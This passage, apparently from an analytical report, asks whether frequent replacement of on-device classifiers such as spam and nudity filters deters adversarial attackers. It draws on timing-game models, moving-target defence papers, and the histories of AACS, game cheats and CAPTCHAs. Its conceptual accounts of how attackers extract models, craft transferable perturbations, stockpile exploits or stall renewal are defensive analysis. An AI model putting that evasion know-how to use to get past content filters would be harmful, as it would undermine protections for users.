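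Sometimes there is no stable outcome. If a re-attack cost $1,500 instead of $1,000, the attacker would give up at 1.9 days. The company could then save money by ending the releases, but that would bring the attacker back and give the company a reason to start again. Laszka and colleagues show that this cycle can be broken by "non-targeting" attackers, who try so many victims that no single defender affects their plans. A defender who keeps moving because of them may also deter an attacker who targets that defender specifically. Hobbyists who publish attacks on classifiers could have a similar effect, since they give the company a reason to keep replacing the model even when nobody profits from attacking it.

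Limiting how often each side can move can also change the result. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* studies a game with such limits and several resources, and proves that at least one equilibrium always exists when attack times are fixed.

In Li and Zheng's game, the attacker notices each change immediately but has to guess which configuration the defender has switched to. A company could create similar uncertainty by sending each phone one of four models. If an attacker could prepare for only one of them, each attack would work on a quarter of the phones, and T* in the original example would rise from 2.5 days to 4. This advantage would shrink if the attacker could get all four models by buying a few more phones.

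In Tulane University's browser game *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, the attacker also chooses how fast to search. The computer plays the attacker and pays more for faster searches. The human defender has 60 seconds to score as many points as possible and doesn't know the attacker's search speed at the start. The instructions suggest working out that speed before deciding when to move.

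### Attacks that survive a release

*FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, drops the assumption that a defensive move removes the attacker completely. After each defensive move, the attacker keeps a random fraction of the control they had, one half on average. The attacker also earns something while an attack is still in progress, like someone whose altered images get past a classifier occasionally at first and more often as the attack improves.

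In their numerical example, a complete attack takes 3.3 units of time on average. The defender should move every 0.87 units if a move costs 0.2, and every 1.47 units if it costs 0.4. Both intervals are much shorter than the average attack because waiting for the attack to finish would let the attacker's partial gains build up. The defender should move more often against a faster attacker, until attacks become so fast that giving up is better.

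Measuring only the time to a fully working attack could make a rotation schedule look safer than it is. An attack that works on 20% of images after an hour and 90% after two days may do considerable harm before the company counts it as successful.

### Does control lose value over time?

In the original game, control next year is worth as much as control today. An attacker who could break an undefended system once and keep it forever would therefore always find the attack worthwhile, whatever it cost. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, gives less weight to later gains and costs. Permanent control then has a limited value, so an expensive enough attack isn't worthwhile even if the defender never moves.

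If the value of an attack falls by half each year, permanent control is worth about 1.44 years of earnings at the current rate. For an attacker who earns $2,000 a day, that is about $1.05 million, so a re-attack cost of a few hundred dollars is far too little to deter them. But if an attack costs $800, a classifier that would earn the attacker less than about $1.50 a day is safe without any rotation. Many classifiers on ordinary phones may fall below that threshold.

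Discounting also makes defenders move less often, because the cost of a move comes immediately and the benefit comes later. Defenders also start the game in control, when control is worth most.

It can also produce several equilibria. In one of Merlevede and colleagues' examples, the defender cares mostly about the near future, while the attacker is much more patient. In one equilibrium, both sides move fairly slowly, and the defender scores 0.69 and the attacker 0.67. In another, the defender moves almost eight times as often and the attacker nearly three times as often, and their scores fall to 0.38 and 0.09. Both would prefer the slower pace, but neither can gain by slowing down alone, so a company and an attacker could get stuck in an expensive race. In a third equilibrium, the defender never moves.

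### When an insider helps the attacker

Researchers still use the original game with regular moves. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who may steal from the defender, leak information by accident or take payment from the attacker. The defender doesn't know which kind of insider it faces. In each case, the insider reduces the value of the defender's control without changing who is in control.

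An insider could do more damage to rotation by leaking the next model before its release. An attacker who received it two days early could have the attack ready on release day, which would remove the delay that makes the $16,530 release worthwhile. The company would need to protect unreleased versions carefully, even though every version becomes easy to obtain once it ships.

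## Can new versions be made cheaply enough?

A company can make a new version by changing a tested model slightly at random and retraining it briefly, instead of training one in full. For ordinary rotation this saves little, because computing accounted for only about $530 of the $16,530 estimated for the cheapest release. The bigger benefit is that each phone could make its own version, so an attacker who extracted a model would have a copy of only that phone's classifier.

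### Retraining on the device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed a system like this for cars that read road signs. Song, Yan and Tan (2021), in *DeepMTD*, later tested the design against smarter attackers. It works as follows:

1. The car stores the factory's model, called the base model, and the images used to train it.
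2. When its computer is idle, for instance while an electric car charges overnight, it copies the base model and adds a different random amount to each weight.
3. It trains the altered copy on the stored images until accuracy on a separate set has stopped improving for five rounds, then keeps the best version.
4. It repeats this with new random numbers until it has, say, 20 models.
5. All 20 models judge each road sign and the majority decides. Disagreement among them suggests an attack, and the car can ask the driver to check.

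Starting from an altered copy took 11 to 18 rounds of training, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer board with its own graphics processor, making 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes, or just over two minutes each. If the board ran at 30 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for all 20 would cost about a third of a cent. Ten million devices would then use about $34,000 of electricity to make 20 models each, or $1,700 to make one each, and the devices' owners would pay for it.

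The base model classified 96.6% of ordinary road signs correctly, and the 20 models together classified about 97% correctly. Adversarial examples that always fooled the base model fooled a newly trained model of the same design about 7% of the time on handwritten digits and road signs, and 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 images. With 20 models voting, the best settings stopped 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and road signs.

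Parts of this design would be awkward on a phone. At one setting, the system would ask the driver about one ordinary road sign in 25, which may be acceptable in a car. But a nudity filter that asked the user to check a picture would have to show them that picture. Retraining also requires the training images, so every phone with such a filter would have to store a large collection of explicit pictures.

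### Faster ways to make variants

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to retrain on the device. It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The manufacturer trains the hypernetwork once. The device then feeds it random numbers and gets a complete classifier in about 0.1 milliseconds, over a million times faster than retraining. A car can therefore use a new group of models for every frame from its camera.

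Making new versions quickly matters because a group of models gives little protection once an attacker has a copy. If the car kept using a stolen group, altered signs could get past its check for disagreement among the models 52% of the time, with false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary signs. A stricter check reduced this to 37% but increased false alarms to 5.2%.

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) keeps a pool of models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries. Each pool contains ten altered copies of a base model, each retrained on its own version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted. Some of the copies also get adversarial training. The most confident model classifies each image. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy on ordinary images at 83% to 85%, while adversarial training of a single model reduced it from 84% to 75%.

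Qian, Guo and colleagues (*EI-MTD*, 2020) spread six small models over six Raspberry Pi computers. They first trained a large model to resist attacks, then trained the small ones to reproduce its outputs while penalising them for being vulnerable to the same alterations. A controller chooses which device classifies each picture, so an attacker can't tell which model will be used. But on phones this would mean sending private pictures to other people's devices, which would defeat the main purpose of an on-device filter.

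| Design | Cost of renewal | Attack success without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 45 minutes for 20 models | 100% on the base model | About 2% at the best settings |
| Sardino | 10 milliseconds for 100 models | 37% or 52% on a stolen group still in use | 2.5% to 12%, using attacks made on a separate model |
| Morphence | Retraining ten models, some of them adversarially | 99% on CIFAR-10 | 56% to 59% |
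| EI-MTD | No renewal; a cluster of 20 graphics processors trains the six models | 71% on one of the fixed models | 59% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the researchers used different pictures and attacks. The Morphence row shows the share of pictures the system got wrong under an attack that changes each picture as little as possible. Against a cruder attack called FGSM, Morphence did about as well as ordinary adversarial training.

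### Do old attacks survive renewal?

Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing a pool stops attacks that worked on the previous one. They made adversarial examples by repeatedly querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on the next four. About 13% still worked on handwritten digits, but 79% did on CIFAR-10.

This is close to a direct measurement of the survival share (s), though for research models rather than a deployed filter. In the running example from the break-even model, the ceiling on a release's cost at s = 0.13 would be $17,400 if the attacker persists, so the $16,530 release would narrowly pay for itself. At s = 0.79, the ceiling would be $4,200 if the attacker persists and $9,200 if the attacker gives up, so the release would lose money either way.

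The 79% is much higher than the 17% that Song and colleagues found on the same collection of pictures. One likely reason is that their attack made the smallest alteration that would fool the base model, so even a slight change in the model could undo it. When they allowed larger alterations, more of the attacks worked on a new model.

An attacker who expects the model to change can therefore make each alteration larger than it needs to be. Larger alterations are easier for a person to notice, which matters on a road sign but may not matter much in a spam message. The low survival figures for DeepMTD are probably too optimistic for a spam filter, whose attackers don't need to be subtle.

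### If every phone has a different model

With a shared model, the attacker pays the re-attack cost (K) once and can then attack every phone. If every phone has its own model and the attacker must extract each one, the cost grows with the number of phones attacked. At $500 per extraction, attacking 1,000 phones costs $500,000 instead of $500. Even if an AI agent cut the price to $50, attacking a phone would be worthwhile only if it earned the attacker more than $50. Most spammers couldn't extract the models at all, because they have no access to their victims' phones.

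Attackers would have to prepare attacks on the models they have and hope that these transfer to the others. If such an attack works on a fraction *q* of phones, the attacker's daily earnings fall from *v* to *q* × *v*, and the company's daily losses fall from *L* to *q* × *L*. In the running example, *v* is $2,000 and *L* is $10,000. If *q* is 0.07, the attacker earns $140 a day and the company loses $700. If *q* is 0.5, the attacker earns $1,000 a day and the company loses $5,000.

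Giving each phone its own model provides this benefit every day without a new release, but it also makes rotation less valuable, so it is partly a substitute for replacing everyone's model often. If *q* is 0.5, half of the harm is already gone, and the ceiling on the cost of a release falls from $25,000 to $15,000, even if the attacker gives up. The $16,530 release would then no longer pay for itself.

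### Attacks on the whole family

The value of *q* depends on how alike the variants are. An attacker who has the base model and the training images can run the same program as the phones to make as many variants as they like. Song and colleagues tested this by making 20 variants and looking for alterations that would fool as many of them as possible.

The results were much worse for the defender. On a single new model the attacker had never seen, these attacks worked 38% of the time on digits, 52% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on road signs. The attacker could make the 20 variants with less than an hour of computing, which would cost about $2 at the H100 rental price given earlier, though searching for alterations that fool all of them takes longer than attacking one model.

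Voting helps here too. The system stopped 72% of these attacks, compared with 98.9% of the simpler ones, with false alarms on about 2% of ordinary road signs. Training the defender's models from scratch raised the 72% to 99%, but it also raised false alarms to 4% and took up to four times as much training. An attacker could also train from scratch, which might regain part of the advantage.

Some weaknesses seem to come from the training data rather than from the weights of a particular model. Song and colleagues tested a universal alteration, a single pattern that an attacker can add to many pictures. It fooled the model it was made for on 38% of road signs and a new model on 37%, so retraining gave almost no protection against it. The full system, with its voting and human checks, cut the success rate to 5% but raised false alarms on 11% of ordinary signs.

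Malware detectors have similar problems. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked several moving-target defenses on Android and Windows. They often evaded detection, using both attacks that transfer from other models and attacks that learn from repeated queries. They also worked out important settings of the defenses and how the defenses produced their answers. In a later version of the paper, they report that new attack methods increased evasion by more than 50% and that over 90% of attacks succeeded in some cases.

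In their review *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) object that Rashid and Such left out much-improved versions of some defenses. They also find it unclear how often, if at all, Rashid and Such renewed the models in their test of DeepMTD. If the models weren't renewed, the poor result shows that a fixed group of variants is weak, which Song and colleagues had already found, but it is little evidence about a group that keeps changing.

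### Few designs really replace their models

Ryan and colleagues separate "naive" moving-target defenses, which switch among a fixed set of models, from "full" ones, which make new models while in use. An attacker can eventually study every model in a fixed set. EI-MTD and the malware detector Stratdef are both naive, and in one likely setting Stratdef would use the same model more than 98% of the time.

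Of the 122 papers the review covered, only four described full defenses: DeepMTD, Morphence, Sardino and MTDroid, an Android malware detector from 2024. The review is from April 2026, so there seems to have been little progress on new designs in the preceding year or so. Its own contribution is a set of recommendations for small connected devices. It recommends methods that avoid retraining, as Sardino does, and suggests adversarially training the base model so that every variant inherits the benefit.

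MTDroid trains seven kinds of classifier on different parts of its data and makes several variants of each. Unlike the other three, it tests the variants and discards the weaker ones. When it renews its models, it also adds recently seen files to the training data. This should help it keep up with new malware, but Ryan and colleagues point out that these files have no labels showing which are harmful. If MTDroid labels them with its old models, the new models will be trained to classify any malware the old ones missed as harmless.

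The review also identifies a way to attack the renewal process. Morphence makes its next pool of models in the background and switches to it after a certain number of queries. An attacker could flood it with queries and use up the computing power it needs to make new models, leaving the old pool in place for longer. Replacing models one at a time or using a generator as fast as Sardino's would reduce this risk.

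### When the owner is the attacker

Both DeepMTD and Sardino assume that the attacker can't read the models currently running on the target's device. Song and colleagues argue that someone with physical access to a car would attack the car more directly. That is reasonable, since a person who can open a car's computer could also damage the brakes. But a phone's owner may want to get past a filter while keeping the phone working.

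Giving each phone its own model does little to stop this person, who can extract the variant on their own phone and attack it. A seller can also automate the work for other people by writing one program that finds whatever model is on a customer's phone, calculates the alterations there and applies them to the customer's pictures. Total computing time still grows with the number of phones, but each phone may need only a few minutes. Calculating the alterations took little code for SafetyCore, so the hardest part would probably be reading the model from a better-protected phone.

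Changing models for every picture makes the program harder to write, because a copied model is out of date almost immediately. But the hypernetwork that makes the models stays the same. Song and colleagues found that an attacker with a copy of the hypernetwork did worse than one who had stolen the group of models in use, because the attacker with the hypernetwork couldn't predict the random numbers that determine which models it makes. An owner who controls the phone's software might be able to hold those numbers constant, so that the phone keeps making the same group. Secure hardware could prevent this, though it would also make the models harder to extract.

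Per-device variation is therefore much better suited to a spam filter, where the attacker is a stranger, than to a filter that the phone's owner wants to avoid.

### How much does constant change add?

Phones could renew their variants every night, or for every picture. Computer security has an older version of this idea, in which a system randomly changes details such as where a program sits in memory. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) modeled how well this works against sophisticated attackers, including those who probe a system repeatedly.

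Changing the secret may add less protection than one would expect. Suppose a system uses one of *N* equally likely secret settings, and an attacker can try one at a time. If the setting stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (*N* + 1) / 2 tries on average. If the system picks a new setting at random after every try, the attacker learns nothing from wrong guesses and needs *N* tries on average. With a million settings, that is a million tries instead of about 500,000. Even constant change less than doubles the work, and the defender could get about the same benefit by keeping the setting fixed and doubling the number of possible settings.

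The calculation applies only to guessing. If an attacker needs a week of study before the first attempt, a daily change can make the attack impossible, which is why the attack delay (d) mattered so much in the break-even model. But an attacker who has prepared for a whole family of variants doesn't need to study each phone. An attack with a 52% chance of working on any new variant succeeds in about two tries on average, and one with a 7% chance in about 14, however often the phone changes its model.

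Nightly renewal may do nothing to stop a spammer. A message that gets past half of ten million filters today will get past about five million tomorrow too, though on a different set of phones. Renewal helps against an attacker who can find out which phones are vulnerable and keep returning to them. Otherwise the company has to make the variants less alike, so that each attack works on fewer of them.

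### Nobody can test ten million models

Testing was the largest cost of an ordinary release, and per-device models increase it. Each phone has its own negative flips, and gets new ones with each model change. The earlier budget included 100 hours of labour to test one version. At that rate, testing ten million variants would take a billion hours.

A phone can do some testing itself. Song and colleagues found that checking 100 generated models on 4,410 road signs took 7.2 seconds on the Jetson board. Even this check is too slow for Sardino to change its models for every frame, so the fastest version skips it. Of 100,000 generated models, the least accurate got 94.6% of signs right and the most accurate 96.9%. If each phone used only one model, a user with the least accurate model would see about 74% more mistakes than a user with the most accurate. Sardino avoids most of this difference by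 having many models vote.

An accuracy check also needs labelled pictures on the phone, which brings back the problem of storing explicit images. It would catch a model that is bad on average, but probably not one that blocks messages from a particular bank.

The company could test a sample of variants instead. If it tested 3,000 chosen at random and found no serious faults, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one variant in 1,000 has a serious fault. Across ten million phones, nearly 10,000 could still have faulty models. Automated tests could cover a much larger sample, but they would only find faults that someone has thought to test for.

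When a user complains, the company also needs to know which model made the mistake. Song and colleagues suggest saving the random numbers that produced each model so that engineers can recreate it. This takes very little storage, but a central list of the numbers would be an obvious target, because anyone who stole it and had the hypernetwork could recreate the models too.

A compromise is to make a small number of variants, test each one properly and assign them to phones at random. With 20 variants and 100 hours of testing each, the labour would cost $200,000 per release at $100 an hour. An attacker would need about 72 phones on average to collect all 20, or fewer if resetting a phone gave it a new variant. They could then look for alterations that work on every variant.

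## What happened when disc makers and game companies kept replacing broken protections?

No company seems to have published a record of repeatedly replacing a classifier against determined attackers. The closest evidence comes from other software that runs on the attacker's own machine. Film studios began changing the encryption keys on their discs in 2007, and game companies keep updating their games while cheat sellers try to adapt. Websites also kept changing their anti-spam puzzles, which worked surprisingly well, at least against automated solvers.

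### How disc makers revoke a key

AACS (Advanced Access Content System) encrypts the films on Blu-ray discs and on HD-DVD, a rival format that failed. Each player holds secret device keys that unlock a title key stored on the disc, and the title key unlocks the film. *AACS* (2007), a series of posts from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that someone who copies a player's device keys can write a program that does everything the player can.

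The designers expected this. Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, notes that both formats had ways to recover security for future films. The body that runs AACS can revoke a stolen key so that it doesn't open new discs. But it can't change the discs people already own, so the stolen key will always open those.

Revoking a key can even backfire. Another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series describes a hypothetical attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes the title keys of a few films each week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them, and publishing them lets anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may therefore prefer to tolerate a small leak, and attackers can keep the leak small enough to avoid revocation. A company that rotates a classifier hardly has this problem, because publishing the old version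 does little harm once phones have the new one.

### Felten's model

In a later post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, the computer scientist Ed Felten modelled the contest to find out how much of their protected revenue the studios would keep. Protected revenue is the difference between what they would earn if nobody could break AACS and what they would earn if it had no effect.

The answer depends on two times. C is the average time an attacker needs to break a new player, with the same chance of success every day. L is a disc's commercial lifetime (not the daily loss that L stood for in earlier sections). A disc's protected revenue is highest at release and then declines exponentially, so most of it comes in the first L days. When the attacker uses a break, every disc already on sale loses the rest of its protected revenue. The authority then revokes the key, and new discs are safe until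 the next break. The studios keep about

C / (C + L)

We can see why by treating each dollar of protected revenue as a race between a sale and a break, which take L and C days on average, respectively. If the attacker uses every break immediately, the sale comes first with probability C / (C + L). Felten found that the attacker does better by waiting to use a new break until some time has passed since the last revocation, because the break then exposes more discs.

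If a break takes two weeks and a disc's lifetime is ten weeks, the studios keep 2 / 12, or 17%. If the times are swapped, they keep 83%. Felten had no good data, but guessed that a break would take weeks and a disc's lifetime would be months. A reader replied that the best-selling discs dropped off the sales chart within about five weeks, so the lifetime might be only two or three weeks. If the break time and the lifetime were both two weeks, the studios would keep half.

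### Ninety days' notice

Felten's model lets the authority revoke a key as soon as the attacker uses it. In practice this took months.

In February 2007, a hacker published a key that opened every disc then on sale. The authority responded in April. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), the makers of the affected PC players issued free updates with new keys. New keys are quick to issue, but attackers could have extracted them by repeating their earlier analysis exactly. The makers therefore also had to restructure their programs, which caused the delay, according to the post. Similarly, if a developer retrains a classifier without changing its file format, attackers can extract the new model by repeating their earlier analysis.

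The contracts also caused delay. In *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, a representative named Doherty explains that the authority could technically revoke a key overnight, but that its licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days to fix their players and distribute the patches. The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due on 22 May, about three months after the leak.

SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold disc-copying software, had an updated version ready days before that. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* reports that it worked on a copy of *The Matrix Trilogy* that had shipped early. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority revoked the others. The authority could revoke the new key too, but only after another 90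 days. Even under a contract with a shorter wait, making and shipping discs would have taken several weeks.

Suppose we add the 90-day notice period to Felten's model, again with C at two weeks and L at ten. Suppose also that the attacker starts looking for another key only when the old one stops working. Every disc released during the notice period is then unprotected from its first day, so the studios' share falls from 17% to about 2%. If the attacker already has another key, the share falls to zero.

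A commenter on Felten's post says that stockpiling several breaks would rarely be an attacker's best strategy. That is reasonable if revocation is immediate, but a long notice period gives attackers time to find the next key while the current one still works. They are almost certain to find another within 90 days if a break takes two weeks on average, and they still have a 72% chance if it takes ten weeks.

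The authority later tried "proactive renewal", which meant changing the keys without waiting for a new leak. This was the closest AACS came to rotation. Engadget's *SlySoft stays one step ahead of AACS* (2008) reports that SlySoft's program supported the new keys in April, before the discs were due at the end of the month, so its customers had no downtime. Hobbyists who published keys for free were slower, and took about six months on some later versions. Renewal therefore delayed some attackers, but it did little to help the studios while anyone could buy SlySoft's program.

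The attackers were still at work many years later. VideoHelp's *Complete Version history* of the same program shows that a release in March 2024 included keys for almost 10,000 ultra-high-definition discs. That release and the ones just before and after it all added support for new discs. The program's sellers had to keep working, but they could spread the cost over all their customers.

### Could someone hold back an attack on a classifier?

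SlySoft's trick depended on the rule that new discs must play on players people already own, so a secret key from any unrevoked player also works on discs that nobody has made yet. Classifiers don't have to follow such a rule, and an attacker can't calculate adversarial examples from the weights of a model that the company hasn't trained.

An attacker can hold back a method, such as a second way to open a protected model file, a flaw in a phone's secure hardware, or a trick like the invisible characters that fooled Apple's text filters. The attacker loses nothing by waiting while the current attack still works. When an update stops that attack, the other method is ready, so the attack delay (d) is close to zero.

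Without that delay, only the attacker's costs can make attacking unprofitable. If nothing survives an update and the company releases a new version every 90 days, the re-attack cost (K) must exceed 90 days of the attacker's earnings. The attacker in the running example earns $2,000 a day, so K would have to exceed $180,000, far more than a few weeks of an engineer's time costs.

Disc makers had an easier job than a classifier's owner in one way, because a film looks the same when decrypted with a new key, whereas a retrained classifier makes new mistakes. Replacing keys still caused trouble for honest customers, who couldn't play new discs until they updated their players.

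Revoking a key was also more thorough than replacing a classifier. A revoked key is useless on new discs, so the survival share (s) is zero, whereas some old attacks may still work on a new classifier, as they did in Amich and Eshete's tests. But a company can send a new classifier to phones already in use, and the studios could not change discs they had already sold. The failure of AACS is therefore strong evidence against slow replacement and weaker evidence against fast replacement.

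### The market for game cheats

Game companies can replace their software much faster because they send updates over the internet. The cheats they try to stop read a game's memory while it runs on the cheater's own computer. Most cheats sold for shooting games show opponents through walls and aim automatically. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that the user is the attacker and helps the attack succeed, unlike someone whose computer has a virus. A phone owner who wants to get past a filter is in the same position.

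Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly by subscription. They estimated sales from each site's traffic and average monthly price, assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors buy something, as at ordinary online shops. This gave total sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, with 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The true figure may be higher, because payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while their method would have given at most 3,699.

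An average site would therefore take in about $440 to $2,500 a day, so the $2,000 in the running example looks plausible for a professional seller. However, these figures are sales rather than profits, and most sites sell cheats for several games.

The researchers also tested the protection of 11 games by trying common cheating techniques. The strongest systems run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the strongest of all starts when the computer does. Finally, the researchers followed the status pages of nine cheat sites for 37 days to see how often each cheat was available. The table leaves out one game for which they could follow only one cheat.

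| Game, from strongest protection to weakest | Cheats followed | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 17 | 50% | 53% |
| Fortnite | 29 | 70% | 85% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 9 | 88% | 100% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 16 | 83% | 89% |
| The Finals | 17 | 83% | 94% |
| Overwatch 2 | 10 | 74% | 100% |
| Apex Legends | 25 | 77% | 97% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 15 | 72% | 100% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 11 | 86% | 97% |
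| Battlefield 1 | 3 | 98% | 100% |

Stronger protection seems to make a game's cheats more expensive and less reliable, although no protection stops cheating altogether. The strength of a game's protection had a correlation of 0.948 with the price of its cheats and −0.765 with their uptime, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price.

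But average uptime doesn't show that, for every game in the table except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was available for the whole 37 days. A Valorant player subscribed to the right one would have noticed no interruption. If attackers can switch suppliers, the company has to stop the best cheat, not just the average one.

The higher prices also suggest that sellers pass some of their costs on to customers. The deterrence interval (T*) depends on K divided by what the attacker earns per day, so it stays the same if a seller's costs and daily income both double. Higher prices presumably drive away some customers, so income is unlikely to rise that much. The company may still benefit from having fewer cheaters, even if every seller remains in business.

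### Did updates stop the cheats?

Collins and colleagues measured how strong each game's protection was but didn't isolate the effect of how often companies updated it. A company that spends heavily on strong protection may also update it often, and the effects of strength and updates would be hard to separate with only 11 games.

The best evidence about updates comes from two updates to The Finals during the 37 days. After the first, a small one, half of the cheats the researchers were following went down within a day. A larger update a few days later listed improvements to the game's anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days before returning.

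Those delays are at least as long as the two days assumed in the running example. But the larger update affected only some of the cheats. Suppose the five were offline for 4.5 days on average, the other 12 kept working, and all 17 did equal harm. The survival share would then be about 0.7. If attacks cost the company $10,000 a day and the sellers always come back, a release is worth at most 0.29 × $10,000 × 4.5, or about $13,000. That is less than the $16,530 estimated for the cheapest release of a small image filter. If half of the cheats had gone offline for that long, the release would have been worth $22,500.

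This calculation probably overstates the effect of the updates, because cheaters also risk bans. A seller may take a cheat offline even though it still runs, because the game company can now detect it and customers would lose their accounts. Many games can also ban the computer itself, and Overwatch 2 requires a new phone number for each account. Collins and colleagues point out that bans on computers make cheats harder to develop, since the developer may have to replace or disguise the machine after each failed test.

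Someone testing altered pictures against a copied classifier takes no such risk, because the company can't see the tests.

Legal action had mixed results. The game company Bungie sued several cheat sites over *Destiny 2*, and all but one of them stopped selling cheats for the game. But those sites all kept selling cheats for other games.

### A different build for every player

*Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, explains why an ordinary game update can break a cheat. To find an opponent's position, a cheat follows a fixed path through the game's memory. When the company rebuilds the game, the path changes and the cheat may read meaningless data. The cheat's developer then has to work out the new path.

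One protection system does this separately for each player. Everyone installs the same basic version, and when it first runs, the system changes where the game keeps its data, how it encrypts that data and the order of its code. It repeats this at fairly regular intervals. A cheat developer can make a separate cheat for every build, which takes a lot of time, or write one cheat that recognises the right parts of the game wherever they are. The talk describes the second option as slow and difficult.

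This resembles giving every phone its own classifier, but it is much easier to test because a rearranged game should still play exactly like the original.

A company could borrow the idea by giving every phone the same weights but storing and encrypting them differently on each one. This wouldn't change the classifier's accuracy, but it would hinder someone selling a tool to phone owners, because the tool would have to find and read the model on each customer's phone. It would do little against a spammer, who needs only one copy of the weights to prepare messages for everyone.

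The talk doesn't add new evidence on whether updates make cheating unprofitable, and its uptime figures match those of the 2024 study.

Other researchers have paid little attention to how often a company should change its defence. Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, covered 88 papers and compared defences by how well they detect cheats, how much they slow the game, how they affect privacy and how well they scale. Their criteria don't include how often the defence should change. Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026) still call cheats that help players aim a significant threat to the industry.

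### When changing the puzzle was cheap

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, traditionally a picture of distorted letters, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. If spammers write software to solve one kind of puzzle, the site can switch to another. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argue in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that the costs in this contest favour the defender.

Their reason is that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. In most security contests, such as those over spam and viruses, the attacker makes new examples and the defender has to recognise them, which is almost always harder. With CAPTCHAs, the site can invent a new style of puzzle fairly easily, while the attacker has to build software that recognises it.

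One example is Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on web forums. After it became popular, most of the targeted sites changed their puzzles. In October 2008, its author released a version that could solve the standard puzzles of several major forum programs. Some of those programs soon changed their puzzles again, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the standard puzzle of only one major program. Its author had meanwhile added a way to send puzzles to paid human solvers.

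The researchers also tested a program written to solve puzzles from reCaptcha, a service that many websites used. It solved 30% of the early 2008 puzzles it was written for and 18% of a later kind. If every correct answer is worth the same, s was 0.6, meaning the attack kept 60% of its value after that change. But reCaptcha changed its puzzles again within about six weeks of the first public report of the program, and nobody updated the program to solve the new ones.

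Six weeks was probably fast enough to make such a program a bad investment. Motoyama and colleagues assume that writing one costs $10,000, that it succeeds 30% of the time, and that the alternative is to pay people 50 cents per thousand puzzles. The program must then solve 20 million puzzles, in over 65 million attempts, before it becomes cheaper.

The researchers estimate that the solving industry could handle about a million puzzles a day. At one of the two services where they posed as workers, reCaptcha supplied 38% of the puzzles. If that were its share across the industry, solving 20 million reCaptcha puzzles would take 52 days, longer than reCaptcha took to change its design. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automated solvers but gave up because new ones stopped working too quickly.

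This is the clearest case of replacement making an attack unprofitable. However, the spammers kept going by hiring people, who are much less affected than programs by a change of puzzle. In late 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle that asked visitors to pick out pictures of cats. Within about five weeks, a solving service supported it at $4 per thousand, instead of its usual $2. By then, the cheapest services charged $1 per thousand for ordinary puzzles.

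Even at that price, the puzzles reduced the spammers' profits. Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate that a spam message earned about $0.00001. If opening an email account requires a puzzle that costs $0.001 to solve, the spammer must send 100 messages to recover that cost. The email company can make the account unprofitable by closing it before the hundredth message. Google had begun asking for a phone number after suspicious sign-ups, and its accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to buy.

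### Why classifiers are less favourable

A company that relies on a classifier again has the harder task, because it has to recognise unwanted messages or pictures, while the attacker only has to produce one that the classifier misses. The attacker also has a copy of an on-device classifier, whereas a website keeps the program that makes its puzzles on its own server.

Websites could also change their puzzles without sending anything to users' phones. A new puzzle that was too hard to read might annoy visitors, but it didn't cause their bank messages to be marked as spam.

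The solvers' costs have also changed since 2010. Motoyama and colleagues warned that a technological breakthrough could reverse their conclusion, and AI can now break some CAPTCHAs with a high success rate. An attacker with a general image model may not need to pay $10,000 for new software each time a site changes its puzzle.

Some websites also kept alternative puzzles ready and switched to them when an unusual change in the success rate suggested that someone was using a solver. A company could do the same with its classifier by training and testing a spare version in advance, then shipping it when an attack appears. It would still pay for the testing, but the response would take only as long as the download. The company would have to keep the spare secret until then. It would also have to notice the attack, which is easier with a wave of spam than with phone owners who are quietly avoiding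 a filter.
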